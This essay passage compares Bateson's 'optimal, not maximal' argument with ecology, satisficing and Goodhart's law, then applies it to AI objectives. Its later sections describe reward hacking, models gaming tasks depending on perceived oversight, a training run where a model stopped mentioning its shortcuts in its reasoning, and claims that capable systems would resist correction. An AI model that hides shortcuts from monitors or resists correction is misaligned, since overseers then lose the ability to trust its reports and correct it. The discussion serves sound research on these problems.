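A plant whose seeds all sprout has the highest average growth but dies out in the first dry year. The best share of seeds to sprout is about 35%, which multiplies their number by roughly 4.5 over ten wet and ten dry years. Biologists call this *bet-hedging*, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as a strategy that raises the geometric mean at the cost of a lower ordinary average. Delayed sprouting is the classic example, and researchers have clearly demonstrated it in Sonoran Desert plants, according to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*.

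This is awkward for Bateson's argument, because maximizing long-run growth is enough to explain why the plant keeps a reserve of seeds in the ground, without giving flexibility any value of its own.

But even a biologist who knows all the growth rates has to choose a time span before "long-run success" is a definite function to maximize. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated small populations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*. In one simulation, the animals could put their young in a safe habitat, where numbers shrank by 2% each generation, or a risky one, where they grew by 20% two times out of three and otherwise fell by 30%. The ordinary average was highest when all the young went to the risky habitat, and the geometric mean was highest when about 85% did. A mixture also gave the best chance of survival, but the best mixture depended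 on how many generations were counted. In other simulations, populations with the same geometric mean had different chances of lasting 100 generations.

### Does natural selection maximize anything?

The biological version of the objection also assumes that natural selection maximizes reproductive success, or fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch writes in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that ecologists often take this for granted, but most population geneticists doubt it.

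Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. If every tree in a wood stayed short, for example, they would all get the same light and could put more energy into seeds. But a taller tree shades its neighbours and outbreeds them, so height spreads until all the trees are putting energy into tall trunks and none gets more light than before. Each tree may be doing the best it can given the height of the others, even though they could all produce more seeds if they all stayed short.

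Inheritance can also keep organisms away from the best form. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease, so having exactly one is best in a malarial region. If everyone there had one copy, about a quarter of their children would have two and another quarter none. The population therefore settles at a stable mix in which many people don't have the best combination.

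The biologist Alan Grafen tried to justify the ecologists' assumption mathematically. He proved four links between changes in gene frequency and organisms that act as if they were maximizing their fitness. His proofs assume, among other things, that there are no mutations and that every individual faces the same problem. Birch accepts the proofs, but argues that they don't show that evolution usually leads to the best available form or stays there. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that the models in which selection reliably produces adaptations make restrictive assumptions that don't always hold. Paternotte (2020) still defends a general version of the idea that individuals act like maximizers, partly because it helps researchers find hypotheses.

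This dispute weakens the claim that every optimum in nature is part of some larger maximum. It gives Bateson little support, though, because where selection fails to maximize fitness, it often leaves organisms worse off rather than in a healthy balance. Even when selection does maximize reproductive success, the result may not be good for the organism. Pacific salmon, for example, breed once and die. Bateson's optimal values were supposed to be best for the animal, and evolution provides no measure of that.

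### Goods without a common scale

A single score can represent goods that can't replace one another, such as calcium and vitamins. Bateson might have replied that no single scale can measure both, but both affect whether an animal stays alive and healthy, which gives them a common scale. For example, let c and v be the animal's supplies of calcium and vitamins as fractions of what it needs, and let its score be the smaller of the two. With c = 1 and v = 0.5, it scores 0.5, and more calcium doesn't raise the score.

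Some choices lack a common scale. The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), gives the example of two jobs that differ in salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. Suppose someone thinks neither job is better. If that meant the jobs were equal, an extra $100 a year for one would make the person prefer it, but often it wouldn't. A single score has to rate the jobs as equal or one as better, so it can't represent this person's view.

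Groups have the same difficulty when their members want different things. A planner can give each person's wishes a weight and add them up, but choosing the weights means deciding whose interests count. The reply is therefore stronger for Bateson's example of New York than for his examples from physiology.

Simon suggested choosing without weights by setting a minimum for each good and looking for an option that meets every minimum. The Balinese rule that "the village does not lose" set a minimum of this kind.

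### Staying inside limits

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory* for problems of this kind. It is used to find the states from which a system can stay within all of a given set of limits forever, given suitable decisions along the way. Those states form the *viability kernel*.

In the fishery with a carrying capacity of 1,000,000 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.5, suppose the manager promises never to let the stock fall below 200,000 tonnes or the yearly catch below 100,000. A stock of 250,000 tonnes meets both limits today. But it grows by only 93,750 tonnes a year, less than the promised catch, so the manager will eventually have to break one of the promises. The kernel starts at about 276,000 tonnes, and a larger promise makes it smaller:

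| Promised yearly catch (tonnes) | Smallest stock that can support it forever (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 276,000 |
| 120,000 | 400,000 |
| 125,000 | 500,000 |
| 130,000 | None |

This is nearly an exact version of Bateson's budget of flexibility. It also accounts for timing, which his argument from sets left out, because the kernel excludes states that look safe today but lead to trouble later.

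De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues (2011) applied the theory to Peruvian anchovy and the hake that eat them in *Ecosystem Viable Yields*. They calculated the largest catches that managers could guarantee for both species while keeping each above a minimum stock. Unlike the maximum sustainable yield, these figures depend on how many fish there are now, and the guarantee for one species depends on the other. The figures are guaranteed minimums, so boats can take more in good years. De Lara and colleagues warn managers to treat them as "crisis limits", not as targets, because the system is more vulnerable near the edge of the kernel.

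The representation objection applies here too. Aubin (1988), in *Hazy Differential Inclusions*, describes a set of limits by an "indicator" function, usually defined as zero inside the limits and infinite outside, so staying inside is the same as minimizing the function. The guaranteed catches in Peru are also defined as the largest possible. When the future is uncertain, there may be no decision that is sure to keep the system inside its limits, so de Lara (2010) looks for the highest probability of staying inside them and shows that this probability shares mathematical properties with the expected utility that economists maximize.

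Maximizing that probability can cause the same trouble as maximizing other single variables, because a higher value always counts as better. A manager might hold the catch at the promised minimum forever just to raise the chance of success from 99.98% to 99.99%. He could instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance, but the theory doesn't determine whether 95% is the right threshold. Someone has to choose the other limits too. *Co-viability modelling and the ecosystem approach to fisheries management* calls them "normative bounds", which combine ecological and social requirements.

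Limits have a practical advantage, because people who disagree about what a fishery is for may still agree that the fish and the fishing villages shouldn't disappear. They can act on that agreement without first deciding how many jobs a tonne of hake is worth.

### Maximizing a guess

Suppose a fish farmer earns more the more she feeds her fish, but above a certain amount their waste uses up the oxygen in the pond and they all die. Her profit equals the number of kilograms she feeds them a day, or zero if they die. She thinks the pond's limit is equally likely to be 8, 10 or 12 kilograms a day.

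If she takes the middle value as true and feeds 10, she earns 10 two times out of three, or 6.7 on average. Feeding 12 earns only 4 on average. Feeding 8 is always safe and earns 8. She therefore does better on average by staying well below her best guess of the limit than by feeding right up to it. But a critic can point out that 8 also maximizes her *expected* profit, so her mistake was to ignore her uncertainty, not to maximize.

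The critic is right as long as the farmer knows what could go wrong and how likely it is. If she doesn't know that a pond can run out of oxygen, her model will predict that more feed always means more profit, however carefully she calculates. A rule such as "don't feed more than similar ponds have survived" could save her fish, because it is based on evidence that her model leaves out.

The rule can still fail. A heatwave may lower the safe amount, just as hot summers made old spruce plantations more vulnerable than expected from their records. The rule can also be too cautious. If the pond could always have taken 12 kilograms, a farmer who stays at 8 gives up a third of her possible profit and may never find out. So a limit works better than a guess only when it is based on better evidence, or when the loss from going too far is much larger than the gain from getting closer.

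### Taking what is good enough

Simon's best-known alternative to maximizing is *satisficing*, looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. In his 1955 paper, the owner of a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers more, without needing to rank every possible sale. Simon estimated that a similar method could cut the number of lines of play to consider in the middle of a chess game from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

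Satisficing can look like maximizing with a penalty for time spent searching. Suppose the owner gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to sell by the third day. On the last day he must take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000. He should therefore refuse anything below $15,000 on the second day. That makes the expected price $16,250 if he waits past the first day, so he should refuse anything below $16,250 on the first day. He maximizes the expected price by taking the first offer that is good enough.

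Simon works out this result in an appendix, then points out that to use it the owner must know the probability of every offer on every later day. An owner without that information might start with a high price, watch what buyers offer and adjust. Simon answers the critics that people generally don't know the costs of searching or the weights of their different goals, so telling them to include those costs doesn't help. He later distinguished *substantive* rationality, which depends on whether an action suits a person's goals and circumstances, from *procedural* rationality, which depends on how the person reaches the decision. A score can describe the owner's choice afterwards without giving him a procedure he could have followed.

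Simon didn't think this made maximizing irrelevant. He accepted that comparing two procedures usually requires a broader standard that applies to both. We can therefore judge satisficing by a score without expecting the owner to calculate that score.

Satisficing doesn't automatically protect a reserve either. Simon suggests that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find. A fishing community might therefore come to expect larger catches after several good years, and then find it hard to cut back. Simon also suggests that people judge each choice partly by its immediate reward and partly by the position it leaves them in, as with savings, which is closer to Bateson's argument. Economists later built formal models of the value of keeping options open.

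### What changes in practice

For someone who knows the right objective function and can calculate its peak, seeking the optimal value of a variable is the same as maximizing that function. The phrase "optimal, not maximal" is still a useful warning against mistaking one variable that contributes to the objective for the objective itself.

Aiming for an optimum makes more difference to someone whose model is incomplete, especially in the Bali paper's version, where each supply only has to stay within tolerable limits. A doctor who believes that exactly 5 units of calcium is best has a reason to treat a patient at 4.8. If the evidence shows only that people do well between 4 and 6, she can leave the patient untreated and watch for signs that the limits are wrong. The patient's calcium also stays free to change when the body has to adjust to something else. A critic can still describe this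 as maximizing a score that is flat from 4 to 6, but the doctor would be following the range, with no reason to look for a single best value that her evidence can't identify.

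## Is this the same argument as Goodhart's and Campbell's laws?

Bateson's argument is different from Goodhart's and Campbell's laws, though all three are reasons not to rely too heavily on a single number. Goodhart and Campbell worried that a measure would often stop tracking its goal once people acted on it. A better objective can have the same problem, because someone still has to measure it. Bateson thought a system could lose its flexibility even if the measure stayed accurate.

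### Money, crime and exams

Around 1970, the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that he found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result to argue that it could drop its direct limits on bank lending and rely on interest rates instead. It did so in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down for "broad" money, which includes deposits that pay interest. Goodhart thinks this happened in large part because banks, once free to compete, offered much better interest on deposits.

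Goodhart noticed that similar relationships had failed in most developed countries, and that the failure was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In a joking footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he proposed that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has since called this a throwaway line based on limited observation.

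The British government made broad money an official target anyway. When the Bank removed a later set of controls in June 1980, lending that banks had routed around them came back into the figures. Broad money jumped by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s while inflation fell.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated his law in the 1970s. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some he may not have committed. This made the police statistics less accurate and distorted how the justice system treated burglars. Campbell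 admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which discusses the growing audit of British universities. She argues that the more people expect good exam results, the less well exams distinguish one student from another. That can happen without cheating, if nearly everyone has learned enough to get full marks. Strathern also says assessment has a "runaway character", and "runaway" was Bateson's term for a vicious circle.

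### Four hours in the emergency department

In the 2000s, England's health service set hospitals a target for seeing emergency patients within four hours. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarizes Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on the system. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients in time, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, or put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Others cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency department.

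Some of the 21-point gap may come from patients who misremembered or counted from a different moment. The gap also doesn't show that the target failed, since waits could have fallen by less than hospitals reported. But it does show why an independent measure is useful. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015), Goodhart points out that authorities who set a target often want to claim success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

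### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together:

| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for luck and other errors | The tallest basketball players are rarely the most skilled |
| Extremal | Selection reaches values where the usual relationship no longer holds | A man nearly nine feet tall may have trouble walking, let alone playing |
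| Causal | Someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Forcing a barometer's needle to "fair" doesn't stop the rain |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' consent to meet sales targets |

Goodhart's own case involved at least two of these. The Bank's new policy changed how banks competed for deposits. That competition may also have let some customers borrow money and immediately redeposit it at a profit, which inflated the figures further.

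The regressional mechanism stretches the meaning of Goodhart's law, because it doesn't require anyone to react to the choice of measure or any regularity to collapse. A coach who picks only the tallest players can get disappointing results even if height and basketball skill stay related exactly as before.

### Why large errors matter

How disappointing those results are depends on how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from

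M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ is the error. They assume at first that the error is independent of the goal, then ask what happens to G when someone accepts only the highest values of M. The answer depends on the error's *tail*, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a fund receives equal numbers of good and poor research proposals. A good one is worth 10 points and a poor one 0, but reviewers' scores add a random error. The fund accepts every proposal that scores above a cut-off. The table gives the share of accepted proposals that are good, for three kinds of error:

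| Cut-off | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 30 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 40 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 110 | Almost 100% | 73% | 57% |

(The normal error has a standard deviation of 10 and the exponential error a mean of 10. With the power-law error, the chance of an error above x is (10/x)³ for any x above 10.)

To score above 110, a good proposal needs an error of more than 100 and a poor one needs an error of more than 110. With the power-law error, the chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,331, so a poor proposal passes about three-quarters as often as a good one. With the normal error, the larger error is about 40,000 times rarer than the smaller one. A stricter cut-off therefore helps when the tail is thin, makes no difference when it is exponential, and does harm when it is thick. Even with the power-law error, though, the fund still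 does slightly better than if it had picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection is useless and *strong* when it does harm. As a rule of thumb, they suggest selecting at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about half of all candidates, and with 0.99 it is about 14%. By this rule, selecting only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

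These figures apply only to some thick-tailed errors. If the goal and the error are both normal and the correlation is 0.99, another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas implies that the measure stays informative until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. The goal keeps improving even after that. A thick-tailed error can also be fairly safe if the goal has a thick tail too. In one of their examples, harm begins only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million, although the rule of thumb puts the limit near one in 256.

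The assumption that goal and error are independent also matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it in two cases. When goal and error are both normal, and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between goal and measure falls towards zero among the top scorers. They call this *benign*. In the other case, the error is thick-tailed and large errors are most likely where the goal is low. Choosing the highest scores then drives the goal towards its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random.

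When bad options produce the largest errors, a thinner tail makes the damage worse. For very high cut-offs, the average value of the goal is proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cut-off and b is larger for thinner tails. Making the cut-off ten times higher divides that average by 100 if b is 3, and by 10,000 if b is 5.

Such errors can arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user, whose tastes shift towards whatever the program has already shown. Their measure of satisfaction was right about the user's original tastes but underestimated the shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. But the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They don't offer this toy model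 as proof that real recommendation systems behave the same way. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on how common thick tails are in practice.

### When only one of the arguments applies

In all of these calculations, someone chooses from a fixed set of options, so a bad choice this year doesn't reduce the options next year. Bateson's argument is mainly about how bad choices reduce later options.

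Bateson's problem can occur without Goodhart's. Suppose a fishing community wants the largest average catch it can sustain indefinitely, and measures its catch without error by weighing every fish it lands. In the earlier example of two fish populations, the plan with the highest average catch wiped out the slower-growing one. A community that followed this plan would get exactly what it measured and wanted, but lose a population that might have helped in bad years.

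It is more useful to keep Goodhart's law for cases where a measure diverges from the goal, and to ask separately what else the system can still do. A critic could object that if the lost population matters, the average catch was only a proxy for what the community wanted. One can always extend the goal like this, just as one can always invent a score that an animal maximizes. But then every regret about a decision becomes a case of Goodhart's law, even when the measure worked perfectly and nobody gamed it.

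Exam coaching can cause the opposite problem. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, schools hired contractors to teach children who were behind and agreed to pay them according to gains in test scores. Campbell reports that the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed how much the children had learned, but a school can drop such a contractor and use a new test the following term because it still has its teachers, timetable and other subjects. If coaching went on for years and the school let its music and science teachers go, Bateson's argument would apply too.

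Gaming a target can even preserve spare capacity. Thomas and Uminsky repeat a saying from Soviet industry that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%, presumably because planners would then raise the next target. Such a director keeps some capacity unused by misleading the planners about how much the factory could make.

The two problems therefore take different evidence to detect. Researchers can check the measure by comparing it with an independent one, as the survey of English patients did. To check flexibility, they have to see how the system copes with a new demand, such as a flu outbreak at a hospital that is already meeting its waiting-time target.

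### Where the arguments meet

The extremal mechanism is the closest to Bateson's argument. A relationship that holds over ordinary values fails at extreme ones, as it did for his oversized carthorse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes extremal failure more generally, as selection that pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held. That covers cases with no living system and no reserve, such as a spring stretched so far that its pull is no longer proportional to the stretch.

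The arguments also overlap when improving a measured figure makes something unmeasured worse. English hospitals that cancelled operations improved their emergency figures but left other patients worse off, which is the distortion of the activity itself that Campbell described. Such distortion can also use up flexibility, since an ambulance waiting outside a hospital with a patient on board can't answer another call.

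Whether a neglected activity has to suffer depends on spare capacity. A hospital with idle nurses can shorten emergency waits without cancelling anything. Once every nurse is busy, improving the measured task requires working more efficiently or taking time from other tasks. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell with a formal version of this idea, in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic once the system makes full use of resources.

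### Better measures or more reserve?

Goodhart's law is mainly a reason to improve or change the measure. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends working out what causes the desired result, and imagining how people might game a measure before adopting it. He also suggests using several measures, keeping some of them secret, varying them at random or choosing them only after the work is done. Each has drawbacks. Secrecy, for example, makes it harder to cheat but also harder for employees to trust that their employer is judging them fairly.

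Using several measures is the most popular remedy. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including mentoring and the quality of work. They recommend combining numbers with people's own accounts and involving those the decisions affect most. Campbell also expected several imperfect indicators to work better than one, though he noted that the management writer V. F. Ridgway doubted this.

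Most of these remedies wouldn't help the fishery, because its problem isn't the accuracy of the catch figures. A secret or randomly chosen way of weighing the fish would leave the stock just as vulnerable. Measuring the size of each population would help, but only if managers were willing to catch less when one of them shrank. Bateson would advise catching less before the stock was in trouble, and accepting a smaller average catch in return for a larger reserve.

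A reserve would not have helped in Texarkana either, because contractors with more staff and hours could have taught more of the test answers. Reducing the pressure might have helped, for instance by paying contractors a fixed fee instead of a bonus for higher scores, but a fixed fee would also have given them less reason to teach well.

Reducing pressure is therefore the one remedy both arguments can support, but for different reasons and not in every case. The tail results favour it only when large errors are common enough to make further selection useless or harmful. A fund whose reviewers make only small, normally distributed errors loses good proposals by lowering its cut-off. Bateson's argument could still favour a lower cut-off for that fund if the highest-scoring proposals all depended on the same theory and a wider selection would leave it with alternatives if that theory failed.

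## What happens when an AI system maximizes an incomplete objective?

The people who build an AI system have to give it an objective, which usually leaves out some of what they care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, observed that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

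Bateson also thought that maximizing one variable affects the rest, but he expected the others to lose their freedom to vary. In the hypothetical town whose waterworks has two million litres a day to spare, a computer told only to raise factory output would first give the factories the spare water. This would use up the town's flexibility, as Bateson expected. The computer would then take water from the homes because its objective doesn't include them, which is the harm Russell described.

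Russell said "often", and the effect does depend on the objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that extremes are likely when a system maximizes the listed variables, but less obviously so when those variables only need plausible values. A computer told to give the factories one million more litres could stop before it took any from the homes. But as the paper's title warns, minimizing variance can also be dangerous, because a system that tries to hold a variable perfectly steady is still optimizing.

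### Four goods and a reserve

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The machine maximizes an objective that counts only some of these attributes.

Suppose four goods share 100 units of some resource, and the true value of the outcome is the sum of their natural logarithms. The objective counts only the first two goods. At the start each good has 10 units and 60 are unused:

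| Listed goods | Unlisted goods | Unused | Objective's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 60 | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| 40, 40 | 10, 10 | 0 | 7.38 | 11.98 |
| 45, 45 | 5, 5 | 0 | 7.61 | 10.83 |
| 49, 49 | 1, 1 | 0 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| 49.9, 49.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 7.82 | 3.21 |

The machine raises the true value a lot while it is using up the reserve. Once the reserve is gone, it can raise its score only by taking from the unlisted goods. When the two listed goods are at 40 and the two unlisted goods are at 10, adding a unit to a listed good raises the true value by about 1/40, but taking that unit from an unlisted good lowers it by about 1/10. From then on, the true value falls without limit, while the gains in the score soon become tiny.

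Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of harm is guaranteed under two conditions. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any given standard. Second, at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition fails if the goods can replace one another. If the true value were the total amount, for example, 50, 50, 0, 0 would be as good as any other way to use all 100 units. The proof therefore depends on something like Bateson's claim that extra calcium can't make up for missing oxygen. The second condition fails if something stops the unlisted goods from falling too far. With a floor of 3 units under each good, the machine would end at 47, 47, 3, 3, which is worth 9.90 and is still better than the start.

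The order in the table, with the reserve used first, depends on the further assumption that the machine is *efficient* and doesn't waste resources. The objective doesn't require efficiency. A machine that gave no weight to the unlisted goods might destroy them while 60 units sat idle. Switching such a machine off immediately provides the best guarantee anyone can get.

The model also treats the reserve differently from Bateson. The 60 unused units add nothing to the true value, so using them counts as pure gain. Bateson would say the trouble had begun once the allocation reached 40, 40, 10, 10, because no units were left and any new demand would have to take from one of the goods. One could add the reserve to the true value as a fifth good, but the objective could then leave that out too. The model also has no irreversible change, since people can always tell the machine to move the units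 back.

### Keeping the harm in check

One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. In the example, it would stop at 40, 40, 10, 10, with a true value of 11.98. But the designers may have left goods out of the objective because they didn't think of them, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

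They also suggest changing the objective as the machine works, so that it always counts the goods people would currently gain most from. At 40, 40, 10 and 10, these are the two scarce goods. An efficient machine would then move units back towards them, and if people stopped it at 25 of each good, the true value would be 12.88, the highest possible. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they try to change its objective. Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome in theory, but requires both sets of assumptions.

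The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that the model covers only objectives that leave some attributes out entirely, when an objective might instead include everything in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report this criticism and show that objectives that depend on every attribute can be catastrophic too. They also give a simpler example, in which a system controls two railway switches. Its objective matches people's preferences on three of the four possible settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. A strong optimizer will choose the fourth despite the agreement on the other three. However, the example shows only that such an objective can pass a test of average agreement, not how often training would produce one.

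### Reward models

This problem arises in practice when developers train language models. They often train a *reward model*, as a proxy for people's judgement, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Measuring what happens when a language model is optimized too hard against such a proxy would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

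With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how soon the gain turns into a loss. (Precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence between the two.) The score peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

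Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the harm. The researchers think the fall happened mainly because the optimized answers became unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length even after extra length had stopped improving the answers. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, the form closest to Bateson's example of the oversized horse.

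Those experiments used models related to GPT-3, but later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only an expert model's numerical scores failed within 200 training steps every time, while one that also learned from the expert's written comments held up better.

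Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far developers can safely optimize with a given amount of data. The achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K passes about ln M, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. More data helps very slowly, because raising the limit on improvement by about 41% means squaring the number of comparisons.

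Replacing the reward model during training, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, also has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd ln k to the final score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining on new feedback slows the problem but helps less each time.

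Gao and colleagues thought their formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models could not do. Current models do respond to how people check their work. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. In October 2026 Google described what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the company's account, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report.

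Over the course of training, the model used terms related to cheating 61% less often. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

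This is a clear example of Campbell's and Goodhart's laws. The written reasoning was a useful indicator of cheating until training targeted it. Developers who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

This case is much weaker evidence for Bateson's argument, because nothing in the account shows that the model or the company lost the ability to adapt. Google could discard the run and train again, just as a school could drop a contractor who taught the test answers. Bateson's argument would apply if a company had built several generations of models this way and given up its other ways of detecting shortcuts, so that it could no longer easily go back.

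### Should there be a limit on optimization?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how strongly they optimize. A trained model never fully achieves its objective, because its size, data and training time are finite, and the objective doesn't capture everything the developers want. Whether these gaps cause serious harm depends on how common very large errors are, as in the example of the fund that selects research proposals. Measuring the errors would require a formula for the true goal, which nobody has, so developers can't know in advance where more optimization will start to do harm.

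They add that a capable system would tend to resist correction, since it can't score well if someone switches it off or changes its goal. People might then lose control of it permanently. This part of the argument is closest to Bateson's because it is about an irreversible change, not just a bad score. It is also the most disputed part, and Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who doubt that capable systems would generally behave this way.

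Even without that step, the conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Not knowing where the breaking point lies doesn't show that it is close. Maier and colleagues call severe failure a "plausible default", but they acknowledge that their supporting results hold only for specific distributions of errors. Some errors can also help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that certain errors in a reward model make the true reward rise faster than training on the true reward itself would.

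Setting the limit is also difficult. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, but developers who don't know where the danger begins can't tell whether they have left one. Aouad and colleagues' formula offers some guidance, but they tested it with a "gold" model in place of people, so their test can't detect errors that this model shares with the proxy.

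A limit also needs a unit. KL divergence doesn't work across methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to achieve a similar result. Maier and colleagues also suggest restricting what the model can represent, for example by making it smaller. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and smaller reward models made overoptimization worse.

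Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the idea of a limit better support in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to do worse than one that acts at random. A random program managing an electricity grid's software would probably never get a change accepted, while a very capable one could find a disastrous way to score well. But a system with the right amount of capability produces valuable results. The proof doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do, and it assumes that nobody changes the objective later. Developers who can still use that kind of objective or change the existing one have alternatives to a limit.

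Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports findings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. But Google's training run shows why a test shouldn't rely on what a model writes about its own behaviour. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids relying on such statements by planting loopholes in coding tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

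## Does ecology give a reason to build AI that optimizes less?

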